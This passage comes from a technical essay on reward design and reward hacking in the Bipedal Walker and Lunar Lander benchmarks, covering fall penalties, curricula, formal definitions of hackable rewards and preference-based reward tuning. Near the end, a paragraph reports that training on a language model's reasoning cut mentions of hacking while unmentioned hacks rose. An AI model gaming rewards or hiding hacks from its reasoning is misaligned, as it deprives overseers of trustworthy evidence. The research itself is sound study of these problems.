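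They also ran a random policy for 1,000 episodes, and the scores clustered just below 0 and just below -100. They interpret the group near 0 as walkers that twitch but stay upright. Those episodes were probably much shorter than the standard time limit, because random motor settings average half of full torque, which would subtract about 90 points over 1,600 steps.

Wang and colleagues saw agents getting stuck in the same way further along the course. They used evolution strategies to train new agents from scratch on obstacle courses that POET had created. In five runs on each of three courses, the best scores were 17.9 with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged hills and 13.6 with high stumps. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop. One slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until time ran out. Evolution strategies compare total scores, so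 discounting can't explain this. POET had found policies that crossed the same courses, but training from scratch didn't find them.

In other walking tasks, a survival bonus can create a similar trap. The walkers in PyBullet, another physics simulator, normally receive a small bonus for every time step on which they have not fallen. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 using TD3, and tested all the trained agents without the bonus. The default of 1 worked best. Characters balanced without ever stepping forward when the bonus was too large, and fell forward when it was too small. Bipedal Walker has no survival bonus, so standing earns nothing, but the -100 for a fall can still make standing the best option an agent has found early in training. The penalty also outweighs the reward for lunging forward and falling, since one body length earns only 9 points.

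Once a walker can cover more than about 30% of the course, the ranking reverses, so a policy that falls halfway through the course every time scores higher than one that never falls but never moves. This is reasonable for a benchmark of learning to walk, because the first policy has learned much more of the task, but it would be a strange way to rank policies for an expensive robot that a fall could damage.

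A designer can make the penalty for a fall larger than the total reward for progress. *LEAP* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to navigate to a goal, with a reward that scales all the progress in a successful episode to at most 1 point and deducts 2.5 for a fall, so a robot that fell just before the goal would end up at about -1.5. In Bipedal Walker, the penalty for a fall is only 27% of the reward for the whole course.

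### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends on the hull's position and tilt, the requested torque, and whether the hull has touched the ground. Wang and colleagues note that it places "almost no constraints" on how the agent behaves. Many things a person would look for in a good walk affect the score only indirectly or not at all.

A walker that finishes the course earns 364 for progress at any speed, because a faster walker earns more per time step but takes fewer time steps. Finishing within the time limit requires an average of only about 2.6 units per second, or a little over one body length per second. Above that speed, a faster walker scores higher only if it uses less total torque. ElegantRL's *Example 2*, a tutorial for a reinforcement-learning library, describes the task as "moving forward as fast as possible", which can therefore be misleading.

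Training with γ = 0.99 favours speed much more strongly. Before subtracting the penalty for motor use, crossing the course at a steady pace has a discounted return of about 45 if it takes 800 steps and 23 if it takes 1,600. An agent may therefore learn to hurry even though the benchmark gives no points for speed.

The 2017 paper on rough terrain replaced the standard reward with one meant to make the walker move as quickly as possible. The new reward for each step is the walker's speed, with a smaller penalty for hitting the ground. But every step lasts the same amount of time, so the sum of the speeds is again the distance covered, multiplied by a constant. Without discounting, a slow walker that finished would get the same total as a fast one.

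Bipedal Walker has no separate reward for finishing either. A walker that stops just short of the line loses a fraction of a point. *LEAP* includes two terms that Bipedal Walker lacks, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.002 points for every step taken.

The reward also doesn't measure gait, the pattern in which the legs move, or use the legs' ground-contact readings. A walker could alternate its legs, hop on both or drag one behind it, and the score would differ only through progress, torque and falls. Symmetry between the legs adds nothing to the score, and careful foot placement matters only when it prevents a fall. A knee on the ground isn't penalized, because only contact with the hull ends the episode.

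The score also doesn't reward smooth movement. The motor penalty depends on the size of each setting, not on how much it changes. A motor that switches between full torque forward and full torque backward on every step incurs the same penalty of 0.028 points per step as one that pushes steadily at full torque in one direction.

Researchers who train more realistic walking robots often reward these qualities separately. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) combines terms for speed, heading, posture, gait, smoothness, energy and joint safety. It also adds rewards for stepping on successive stairs in order and for placing the foot near the centre of a stepping stone, and penalties for feet that cut into the front of a stair.

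*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) penalizes slipping feet, joints near their limits and abrupt changes from one action to the next. The penalty for abrupt changes starts at a weight of 0.1 and rises to 0.4 during training, so that it doesn't suppress early exploration. Bipedal Walker applies its full fall penalty from the first episode, when the learner most needs to experiment. Some of the newer terms would make no sense for Bipedal Walker's two-dimensional robot, because it can't drift sideways or turn off course.

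### A task made almost entirely of shaping

In Bipedal Walker, only the term that the code calls "shaping" rewards the agent for walking forward. Without it, the agent would receive only a small penalty for torque and a penalty of 100 for falling or backing off the edge, so the best policy would be to stand still with as little torque as possible until time ran out. Lunar Lander without its shaping would still have the goal of landing somewhere.

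The word "shaping" is misleading here. To meet the conditions of the theorem by Ng and colleagues, a designer would have to cancel the walker's accumulated reward for progress at the end of every episode. Walking the whole course would then earn no more than standing at the start. Distance covered is the objective in this task, so the designer has no separate success signal for checking whether rewarding distance produces the kind of walking they had in mind.

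## The hardcore course and the price of falling

The hardcore version of Bipedal Walker has the same robot, sensors, reward and solved threshold as the normal one, but a somewhat longer time limit. The main difference is the ground, which gives the walker about a dozen chances per episode to fall and incur the 100-point penalty.

### Stumps, pits and stairs

The course is a chain of 200 segments, each 0.47 simulator units long. After a smooth starting area of 20 segments, the code alternates between ordinary uneven ground and an obstacle, which it picks at random from three kinds. The code on Docs.rs gives their dimensions.

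- A stump is a solid square block, one or two segments wide and equally high. The larger size is 0.93 units high, about 40% of the length of the walker's leg.
- A pit is four segments deep, with an opening two or three segments wide. The hull is longer than the opening, so the robot can't drop in flat, but a leg can.
- A staircase has three or four steps, each one segment high and four long. It leads up or down with equal probability.

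Five to nine segments of ordinary ground separate each obstacle from the next, so an average course has about twelve obstacles, one every 6.5 units. The layout changes every episode, so an agent can't memorize a sequence of movements.

Some researchers use a simpler course under a similar name. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its task on the hardcore version, but its course has only evenly spaced stumps of uniform height. Scores from such a course can't be compared directly with scores from the standard one.

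### What the lidar shows

The walker's ten lidar rays fan out from straight down to almost straight ahead. Each measures the distance to the nearest ground, up to 5.33 units. A stump ahead shortens some readings, and a pit lengthens them. CARL, a library for varying the physical constants of such tasks, lists the 5.33-unit limit among its settings.

The hull's centre is a little over 2 units above the ground. From that height, a ray can hit level ground up to about 4 units ahead. A walker that crosses the course in 1,000 steps has about one second to adjust its stride before it reaches that point.

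None of the lidar rays point backwards, so once the hull has passed over a stump, the agent no longer sees it, although the trailing leg still has to clear it. A policy without memory then has to rely on the joint angles and ground-contact readings.

### Why the same reward is harder to learn from

A walker that clears each obstacle 95% of the time finishes about 54% of courses with twelve obstacles. At 90% per obstacle, it finishes 28%. Suppose a clean run scores 320 and an episode that ends in a fall, on average halfway along, scores about 60. To average 300, the walker can fall in only about 8% of episodes, so it must clear each obstacle more than 99% of the time.

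The later obstacles are also hard to practise. A beginner that clears half of the obstacles it meets reaches the fifth in only one episode out of 16. A walker loses 100 points for each failed attempt but keeps everything it has earned if it stops in front of the obstacle. The incentive that makes beginners stand still on the normal course therefore recurs at every obstacle here.

### Published scores

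The agents that come with Stable Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, give an idea of how hard the hardcore course is. *TQC Agent playing BipedalWalkerHardcore-v3* reports an average reward of 208.05, with a standard deviation of 121.38, after 2 million training steps. *PPO Agent playing BipedalWalkerHardcore-v3* reports an average of 48.61, with a standard deviation of 120.68, after 100 million steps. Both agents trained with γ = 0.99. On the normal course, the best TQC agent has a standard deviation of 0.28.

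A spread of 121 points suggests a mixture of completed runs and falls. If every completed run scores 310 and every other run gets the same lower score, only one combination of completion rate and lower score matches both the average and the spread. For TQC, about 59% of runs would reach the end and the rest would score about 64, which fits a fall a little before halfway. For PPO, about 18% would reach the end and the rest would score about -7, which fits a fall after roughly a quarter of the course.

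The failed runs' scores vary, which accounts for some of the spread and makes the true completion rates somewhat lower. Some of the failed walkers may also have stopped rather than fallen. Even so, the TQC agent, which averages 208, probably rarely scores near 208 in any one episode.

*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) reports results that fit the same pattern on its own Bipedal Walker task. It compares ways of choosing training environments, using five seeds for each. Four of the methods average between 88 and 117 points in testing, with spreads of 132 to 144. The paper also reports the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. One seed trained on a hand-made sequence of environments has an average of 37 but an interquartile mean of -7, while another has an average of 165 and an interquartile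 mean of 202. A mixture of failed and successful runs would produce both gaps, because the less common outcome shifts the average but mostly falls outside the middle half.

A walker can have a narrow spread of scores because it does consistently badly. *ddpg BipedalWalkerHardcore v3*, a user's agent on Hugging Face, was trained with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. It scores -122.85 with a spread of only 24.22, so it probably falls early nearly every time.

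Newer algorithms don't necessarily do better either. CrossQ is a more recent algorithm related to SAC. Weights & Biases' report *CrossQ* finds that the algorithm's results vary little between seeds on most tasks, but that it "underperforms when compared to TQC" on the hardcore course, in a comparison using three seeds.

### Making falls cheap

In *FORK*, Wei and Ying (2020) reported solving the hardcore course in as little as four hours on a single GPU, with Google Colab's default hardware. For comparison, they cite an agent that learned from images and needed days on a machine with 72 processors. Their result is often a useful example because they changed the reward as well as the algorithm.

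FORK extends algorithms such as TD3 and SAC with one network that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. Its policy updates also take into account how good the predicted states two steps ahead would be. On the normal course, TD3 with FORK reached a best average of 317.73, compared with 307.97 for plain TD3, and it matched plain TD3's best result in about half as many steps.

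For the hardcore course, Wei and Ying used a variant that drops the predicted rewards and looks only at the estimated values of future actions. They also made three other changes:

1. They reduced the penalty for a fall from 100 points to 5.
2. They multiplied all other rewards by 5.
3. They stored failed and successful episodes in a ratio of 5 to 1 in the replay buffer, the memory of past experience from which the algorithm learns.

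They took the two reward changes from a blog post and came up with the third change themselves. Late in training most episodes succeed, and they argue that these successes would crowd out the more useful failures, because a walker has little more to learn from terrain it can already handle.

Rescaling all rewards together doesn't change the best policy, so we can divide the new rewards by 5, which gives the default reward with a fall penalty of 1 instead of 100. A fall then cancels the reward for only 0.23 units of walking, about a tenth of the robot's body length.

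### The calculation at one obstacle

Suppose the walker is standing in front of a pit. If it stops there, it earns nothing more. If it tries to cross, it succeeds with probability $p$ and walks on, which is worth $V$ discounted points. Otherwise it falls and loses $F$. Trying is better than stopping when

$$pV - (1-p)F > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+V}$$

If the walker moves at a pace that covers the course in 1,000 time steps and γ = 0.99, continuing to walk earns a discounted return of at most about 36 points before subtracting the torque penalty. The table shows how each reward change affects the required success rate.

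| Reward used in training (calculated) | Walking on | Fall | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36 | -100 | 74% |
| Other rewards multiplied by 5 | 180 | -100 | 36% |
| Fall penalty reduced to 5 | 36 | -5 | 12% |
| Both changes | 180 | -5 | 3% |

These figures assume that no more obstacles follow, but on the real course the next one is about 78 steps away. If the walker is no better at crossing that one, clearing the first earns only the 20 or so points available between them. The required success rate then rises to about 83% under the default reward, but only to about 5% under the altered reward.

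An agent that has just encountered its first pit succeeds in crossing far less than 83% of the time, so the default reward favours stopping, and an agent that stops gets no practice at crossing pits. The altered reward removes this incentive by reducing the penalty for falling, so that trying to cross has a higher expected reward than stopping even if the attempt almost always fails.

The 5-to-1 replay ratio probably has a slight opposite effect. The learner sees falls more often than they actually happen, which can make a risky step look worse than it is. This exaggeration does little harm when the penalty is 5 instead of 100.

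### A training aid or a different task

There is a good case for treating the change as a training aid. A fall still ends the episode, so the walker loses any further progress, and finishing without a fall remains the best outcome under both rewards. Benchmark rules also allow the change if the evaluation uses the default reward.

With discounting, the default reward also favors more caution in training than the benchmark score does. Under the benchmark score, with half the course ahead, a success rate of about 37% is enough to justify risking a fall. A fall penalty of about 21 would lower the required rate in training to the same level. Some reduction therefore makes the training reward match the benchmark better, but cutting the penalty to the equivalent of 1 point goes much further than that.

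The altered reward arguably defines a different task because, at obstacles the walker crosses between 3% and 74% of the time, the default reward trains it to stop and the altered reward trains it to go ahead. Suppose the walker is halfway along the course and crosses a certain kind of pit 10% of the time. An attempt is worth about +14 points under the altered reward with discounting, but it lowers the default score by about 72 points on average. If the penalty is supposed to represent damage to a robot, the altered reward trains the robot to go on when it should stop.

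The disagreement hardly matters for an agent that ends up crossing nearly every obstacle, because both rewards favor walking on. The evaluation therefore needs to show whether the trained walker gets that far. Wei and Ying link to a video of the hardcore walker during and after training, but they give no score for it and don't state which reward they used to judge the course solved. With the altered reward, a walker would pass 300 points after only 14 units, or 17% of the course, even if it then fell.

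It is also unclear how much FORK itself contributed. On the normal course, the variant Wei and Ying chose for the hardcore task had a best average of 306.44, no better than plain TD3. They don't report a run of plain TD3 with the same reward and replay changes, so the four-hour result could be due mostly to the smaller penalty for falling.

### Hints from an agent that can already walk

Other researchers have kept the reward unchanged and changed what the agent learns from. Yatawatta (2024), in *Reinforcement learning*, an overview for astronomers, trained an agent on the normal course and used it to give hints to a new agent on the hardcore course. In each situation, the older agent proposes settings for the four motors, and the new agent receives a training penalty if its own settings are too far from the proposal.

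The penalty starts only when the squared distance between the two agents' motor settings exceeds 0.5, which leaves each motor free to differ by about 0.35. The new agent needs this freedom because the older one has never encountered a stump or a pit, so its suggested settings there may be wrong. But the older agent can keep walking. A policy that freezes in front of an obstacle will often be far from the older agent's suggestions, so the penalty probably discourages freezing, which the default reward encourages.

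With SAC, the agent that received hints almost reached a reward of 300, and the one without hints scored lower. With TD3, hints also raised the reward, but by much less. Yatawatta attributes the smaller gain to the TD3 agent that supplied the hints, which had not reached 300 on the normal course. Each comparison used one fixed seed, and rewards on the hardcore course varied a lot between episodes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

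### Training on generated terrain

Another approach is to start with easy ground and make it harder as the walker improves. If the obstacles grow slowly enough, the agent can keep succeeding often enough that trying to cross them earns more reward on average than not trying, even with the full penalty for falling. POET does this with a population of courses, each paired with its own agent, and produces specialists for particular courses. Later methods train a single agent for many kinds of terrain.

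ACCEL keeps a collection of courses and makes small changes to those with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. The best possible return is unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from errors in the agent's predictions of its future reward. *TRACED* adds to this estimate the errors of a model that predicts the next state. It also favours courses on which training seems to help with other courses.

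Both describe the walker's terrain with eight parameters, including roughness, stump height and pit width. *TRACED* tested the methods on terrains held back from training, with 100 episodes per terrain and five seeds. The methods included ADD, which uses an image-style generative model to produce difficult courses, and training on random terrain. All the agents learned with PPO, and the reward stayed the same.

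| Method and number of training updates | Hardcore return | Hardcore solved | Pits return | Pits solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random terrain, 20,000 | -17 | 0% | -26 | 0% |
| ADD, 20,000 | 10 | 4% | -8 | 0% |
| ACCEL, 10,000 | 38 | 15% | -65 | 0% |
| ACCEL, 20,000 | 59 | 23% | -65 | 2% |
| TRACED, 10,000 | 87 | 28% | -39 | 2% |

In the hardcore column, choosing the terrain well clearly helped. Training on random terrain produced no solved courses, perhaps because much of it was too hard for a beginner. The *TRACED* agent solved 28% of the hardcore courses and every course on the basic terrain. Its hardcore average of 87 is higher than the 49 of the Stable Baselines3 PPO agent, which trained for 100 million steps, but the two used different settings, so the comparison is only rough. ACCEL might also have scored higher if *TRACED* had run it with the original 16 parallel simulations instead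 of 4.

"Solved" here means a return above 230. POET also requires the walker to reach the end of the course. Without that condition, a walker that loses 30 points to torque penalties could stop permanently after about 71% of the course and still count as solving it.

On the courses with pits, after 20,000 updates, ACCEL solved 2% and scored -65, while ADD solved none and scored -8. ADD probably scored higher because many of its agents stopped or barely moved, which loses points only for torque, while the ACCEL agents walked into the pits and were penalized for falling. Average return therefore ranks the agents that never succeeded above those that occasionally did.

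*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PATH, which starts from easy terrain and raises one or more of the eight parameters at a time. After 20,000 updates, PATH was more robust than the competing methods across a set of test terrains that includes the hardcore course. The paper rescales returns so that -100 becomes 0 and 300 becomes 1. On that scale, a walker that stands still for the whole episode gets just under 0.25.

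## Which unwanted behaviours count as reward hacking

Standing still in Bipedal Walker and landing outside the flags in Lunar Lander are both unwanted. Standing still earns about 0 points on a course worth 364, so it already scores as a failure. Landing outside the flags at x = 0.5 can earn 230 points, which passes the solved threshold. Whether either behaviour is reward hacking depends on how the term is defined.

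### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. The true reward captures what the designer wants, and the proxy is the reward on which the agent trains. If $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

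In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner when clean. If the proxy gives reward only for the attic, cleaning just the attic has a higher proxy return than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, no such reversal exists, even though it still ignores the kitchen.

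The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may act at random, any proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

The proof is easiest if a policy can be picked at random at the start of each episode and followed to the end. Suppose the two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. If we play the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise, both returns rise steadily with λ. For any other policy, the mixture with λ = α matches its true return, and the mixture with λ = β matches its proxy return. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption.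 So α always equals β, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal under the proxy. Harmless proxies can exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line.

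### A true objective for each task

The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states, so it doesn't strictly apply to the lander or the walker, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. But hackable pairs are easy to find by hand once one has written down a true objective.

For the lander, a plausible objective is to come to rest between the flags without the body touching the ground. If success counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the true return is the success rate. With an average opening push, a policy that lands at the centre of the pad 75% of the time, and crashes after a gentle approach the rest of the time, scores about 225 under the benchmark's reward. A policy that always comes to rest on level ground at x = 0.5, outside the flags, scores about 230. The second policy scores about 5 points more than the first, but its success rate is zero instead of 75%.

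For the walker, the objective could be to reach the far end in time without falling. A clumsy walker that always finishes, but averages 41% of full torque for all 1,600 steps, scores about 290, which is below the solved threshold. An efficient walker that scores 335 on a clean run but falls halfway in one episode out of eight averages about 301, so it passes the threshold despite being less reliable.

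Both default rewards are therefore hackable under these objectives. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, so training may not produce the bad policies. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that a learner would never run into, such as an agent learning to wash dishes that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty.

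Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that is *best* under the proxy has a lower true return than some reference policy. Neither default reward appears hackable in this sense. The highest lander scores require coming to rest near the centre of the pad, and the highest walker scores require finishing the course, so the best policy for each reward would do so almost every time.

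### Four kinds of failure

The two definitions apply to reward functions rather than to behaviours, but together they help to sort the behaviours into four kinds.

- A loophole in the reward lets the agent earn a high return while defeating the purpose of the task. A better learner would use it more.
- A stuck learner has settled on a poor policy, although the reward ranks better ones above it.
- An unstated wish is something the designer wanted but never put into the reward.
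- A simulator error makes a behaviour work only because the simulated physics is wrong.

The bicycle that circled its starting point was using a loophole. So was the boat in a racing game that Skalse and colleagues mention, which spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The standard lander and walker don't seem to have a large loophole like these. Their progress rewards cancel on any round trip. The walker can dive over the finish line, but it probably loses more points for tilting than it saves by using less torque.

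Agents usually hover or stand still because their learning has stalled, but the formal definition of reward hacking can still cover some of these cases. Suppose a lander reaches the pad in 30% of its attempts and crashes in the rest. At γ = 0.99, switching to endless hovering raises its discounted return and lowers its success rate to zero, so the two measures are a hackable pair if the discounted return is the proxy. Similarly, a walker that covers a tenth of the course and then falls scores about -64. Standing still would raise its score but reduce its distance, which is a worse result if distance is the true objective. Laidlaw's definition excludes both cases because a more skilled agent would earn far more by doing the task.

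Landing off the pad goes against an unstated wish, since the default reward favours the pad only slightly. A policy that always lands safely at x = 0.5 succeeds every time if the objective is a safe landing on any ground, but fails every time if the objective is to land between the flags.

The walker's gait raises the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) trained a walker with the standard body that averaged 347 points, about 12 more than the top agent on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Ha describes its gait as "reminiscent of a joyful skip". If this skip replaced an ordinary walk that scores 335, it would be a hack if the designer wanted alternating steps, but an improvement if the designer wanted an efficient crossing. Nothing in the reward favours either interpretation, and many designers probably had no view on skipping until they saw it.

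Simulator errors fit the definitions least well, because both definitions take the environment as given. An agent can maximize a perfect reward in a faulty simulator and still be useless outside it. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent for Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier agents that it broke the simulator. In Lunar Lander, a policy may come to depend on the known bug in the position of the side thrusters, and its score would not reveal this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers reward hacking and exploiting a wrong model of the world in one theory. It finds a similar impossibility result, but no counterpart to the guarantee that harmless proxies exist for finite lists of policies.

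### A walker that designs its own legs

Ha's main experiment let the learner change the walker's body as well as its policy. It adjusted the length and width of each of the four leg parts along with the weights of a small neural network. Each length and width could vary by up to 75% from its original value. The hull, the density of the materials and the motors stayed the same.

The learning method resembles evolution strategies, but it also learns how widely to vary each parameter. It draws 192 candidates per generation, each combining a body and a policy, and runs each one for 16 episodes. Training on the normal course lasted 5,000 generations, or about 15 million episodes. The hardcore agents trained for twice as many generations.

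Ha also ran a version with a reward for small legs, which multiplies the usual reward by

$$1 + \log\frac{\text{original leg area}}{\text{new leg area}}$$

The table shows one training run of each version, tested over 100 episodes. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes each failed episode scores 270 points less than a clean one and that failures account for all the spread in scores.

| Course and body | Average score | Leg area | Failed runs (estimated) |
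|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard body | 347 ± 0.9 | 100% | about 0% |
| Normal, learned body | 359 ± 0.2 | 33% | about 0% |
| Normal, reward for small legs | 323 ± 68 | 8% | 7% |
| Hardcore, standard body | 313 ± 53 | 100% | 4% |
| Hardcore, learned body | 335 ± 37 | 95% | 2% |
| Hardcore, reward for small legs | 312 ± 69 | 27% | 7% |

Over ten training runs, learning the body raised the average score from 345 to 354 on the normal course and from 300 to 326 on the hardcore one. Nine of the ten hardcore runs with a learned body reached 300, compared with six of the ten with the standard body. Learning was also faster, even though the search had more parameters to set. In the run that Ha describes in detail, the walker with a learned body solved the hardcore course in 12 hours instead of 40.

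*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) draws a distinction that helps to classify these bodies as exploits or good engineering. It contrasts Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour, with agents that exploit a bug in their simulator. Both are surprising ways to get a high score, and only the user's intentions separate them.

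The hardcore body looks like good engineering. Its rear leg is about 74% longer than the original, so the tallest stump is about a quarter of the leg's length instead of two fifths. The lower part of that leg is also thicker, which Ha credits with keeping the walker stable. The front leg is thinner and easier to move, and Ha suggests that it also works as a feeler for obstacles. The body makes the course easier, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the standard robot, but a human designer might well have chosen something similar.

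The body for the normal course is a more doubtful case. The walker hops on its legs like springs and loses only about 5 of the 364 available points to torque and tilt, compared with 17 for the standard body. But all four leg parts shrank to the minimum width that Ha allowed, which suggests that this limit, not the physics, kept them from getting thinner. Real legs that thin might bend or snap, but Box2D treats the parts as rigid. Ha proposes adding material strength and safety factors to such simulations. Without them, part of the 12-point gain may depend on the simulator leaving out bending and breakage.

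Ha's small-leg reward produced smaller legs but made the walker less reliable. On the normal course the legs shrank to 8% of their original area, which multiplies the reward by about 3.5 if the logarithm is natural. The augmented return therefore rose from 347 to more than 1,100, while the share of failed runs rose from almost none to perhaps 7%. The augmented reward and the objective of finishing every course are therefore a hackable pair. It is hard to call this a loophole, though, since Ha set out to trade some performance for less material. A designer who wanted both small legs and no falls would have had to penalise falls more heavily.

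A clear loophole appeared only when Ha removed the limits on the body. The search then tended to lengthen the rear legs early in training, so the walker could tumble further along the course. With one way of scaling the parts, it produced an extremely tall walker that fell over and landed at the exit. The reward depends on the hull's horizontal position, and a tall enough robot can move its hull across the whole course by toppling. A better learning algorithm would not fix this, because toppling earns nearly as many points as walking and uses very little torque.

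The reward for the standard robot has the same flaw, but the robot's legs are too short to exploit it. This is why the definition by Skalse and colleagues refers to a set of policies as well as to two rewards. Letting the body change enlarged that set, and the 75% limit prevented the hack without changing the reward. Since harmless proxies hardly exist, Skalse and colleagues recommend that designers prevent hacking by restricting the available policies or by limiting how hard the learner optimizes.

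### How much of this is a failure of learning

A sceptic can argue that most failures on the standard tasks aren't reward hacking. Dibachi and Azoulay's walkers no longer stood still once the learning rate was right, and the agents that froze at POET's obstacles had missed policies that could cross them. In each case the reward ranked the behaviours correctly, but the learner failed to find the good ones. Even deliberate tests of flawed rewards don't always produce hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

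The distinction matters because more exploration or a stronger algorithm helps a stuck learner but makes an agent more likely to find a loophole in the reward. Leike and colleagues note that higher performance can make surprising unintended behaviour more likely, but can also make an agent better at avoiding unsafe states.

A reward can rank finished policies correctly and still make learning difficult early in training, so the reward may be part of the problem when a learner is stuck. Wei and Ying got their agent moving in the hardcore version of Bipedal Walker partly by cutting the penalty for a fall.

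The stronger reply to the sceptic is that the designer can't tell from the score alone whether the reward is at fault. An average of 230 on Lunar Lander can come from a policy that always lands outside the flags, which calls for a different reward, or from one that lands on the pad 77% of the time and crashes otherwise, which calls for more training. Training for longer doesn't settle the matter either. In the pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe, the proxy and the true return rise together at first, and then the true return collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so a plot of the proxy alone shows steady progress.

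The sceptic is probably right about the causes of most failures on these two tasks, but a designer can only confirm this by measuring something other than the score. Recording where the lander comes to rest would be enough. For the walker, the designer could count finishes and falls separately and watch a few episodes to check the gait.

### Reward hacking by language models

The comparison with language models has limits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The figures, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Wording related to hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from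 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, such wording stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. As with the lander and the walker, training improved a measured quantity while the thing it stood for got worse, which fits the definition by Skalse and colleagues. But hacking is easier to check in the lander, because a replay shows where it came to rest, whatever its reward was. People who oversee a language model rely partly on its written reasoning to notice a hack, and here the training made that evidence less reliable.

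## Rewriting the reward by hand, by search and from preferences

A designer whose policy keeps landing outside the flags may blame the reward and try changing its weights, which is harder than the short formula suggests. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave this task to eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners with advanced degrees, and only four produced a reward that trained a reliable lander.

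Each participant set eight weights for the continuous version of Lunar Lander. Four applied to changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, two to the use of the engines, and two to crashing and landing safely. The aim was to match the preferences of an expert, one of the paper's authors, who had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better flight in each. The expert cared most about landing on the pad.

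Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, the screen showed the new returns of both flights in every pair, so they could check whether the expert's choice had the higher return. Six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a single number measuring how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices. Nobody trained an agent during the session, because training would have taken too long.

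### How the coefficient works

For each pair of flights, TAC compares the expert's choice with the flight that has the higher return under the participant's reward:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the expert ties. The result ranges from -1 to 1. Without ties, it is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

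The example below compares the default reward with only the ±100 at the end. It uses the scores calculated earlier for a lander without an opening push, and ignores discounting.

| Expert's choice | Rejected flight | Default reward | Only ±100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lands at the centre | Lands at x = 0.5 | 231 against 181 | Tie |
| Lands at the centre | Crashes gently at the pad | 231 against 11 | 100 against -100 |
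| Lands at x = 0.5 | Hovers for 400 steps, then crashes gently | 181 against -57 | 100 against -100 |
| Falls straight down | Hovers for 400 steps, then crashes gently | -140 against -57 | Tie |

The default reward agrees with the expert on three pairs and disagrees on one, so its TAC is (3 - 1)/4 = 0.5. The disagreement is on the last pair, where the expert in the study preferred a quick crash to a lander that wasted fuel before crashing anyway, whereas the default reward gives credit for the gentle approach. The ±100 reward agrees on two pairs and ties two, so its TAC is 2/√(4 × 2), or about 0.71. This sparse reward gets the higher coefficient here, although an agent would find it much harder to learn from.

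### What the participants' rewards produced

Muslimani and colleagues then trained SAC agents with each participant's final reward, using five seeds per reward. They tested five late versions of each agent in five episodes each, for a total of 125 landing attempts per reward. An attempt counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad.

The success rate averaged 0.63 in the group that saw the coefficient and 0.20 in the group that didn't. Participants who saw the coefficient also made slightly fewer adjustments, an average of 44 compared with 50, and reported a workload about 30% lower.

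These averages come from very few people. In the group of five without the coefficient, one reward succeeded in 99% of landings and the other four never did. In the group of six, three rewards succeeded at least 99% of the time, two succeeded 60% and 17% of the time, and one never succeeded. The standard errors are 0.20 and 0.18, respectively. If one more reward in the smaller group had worked as well as the successful one, that group's average would have doubled. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. I think the benefit is plausible, but the evidence for the lower workload is somewhat stronger.

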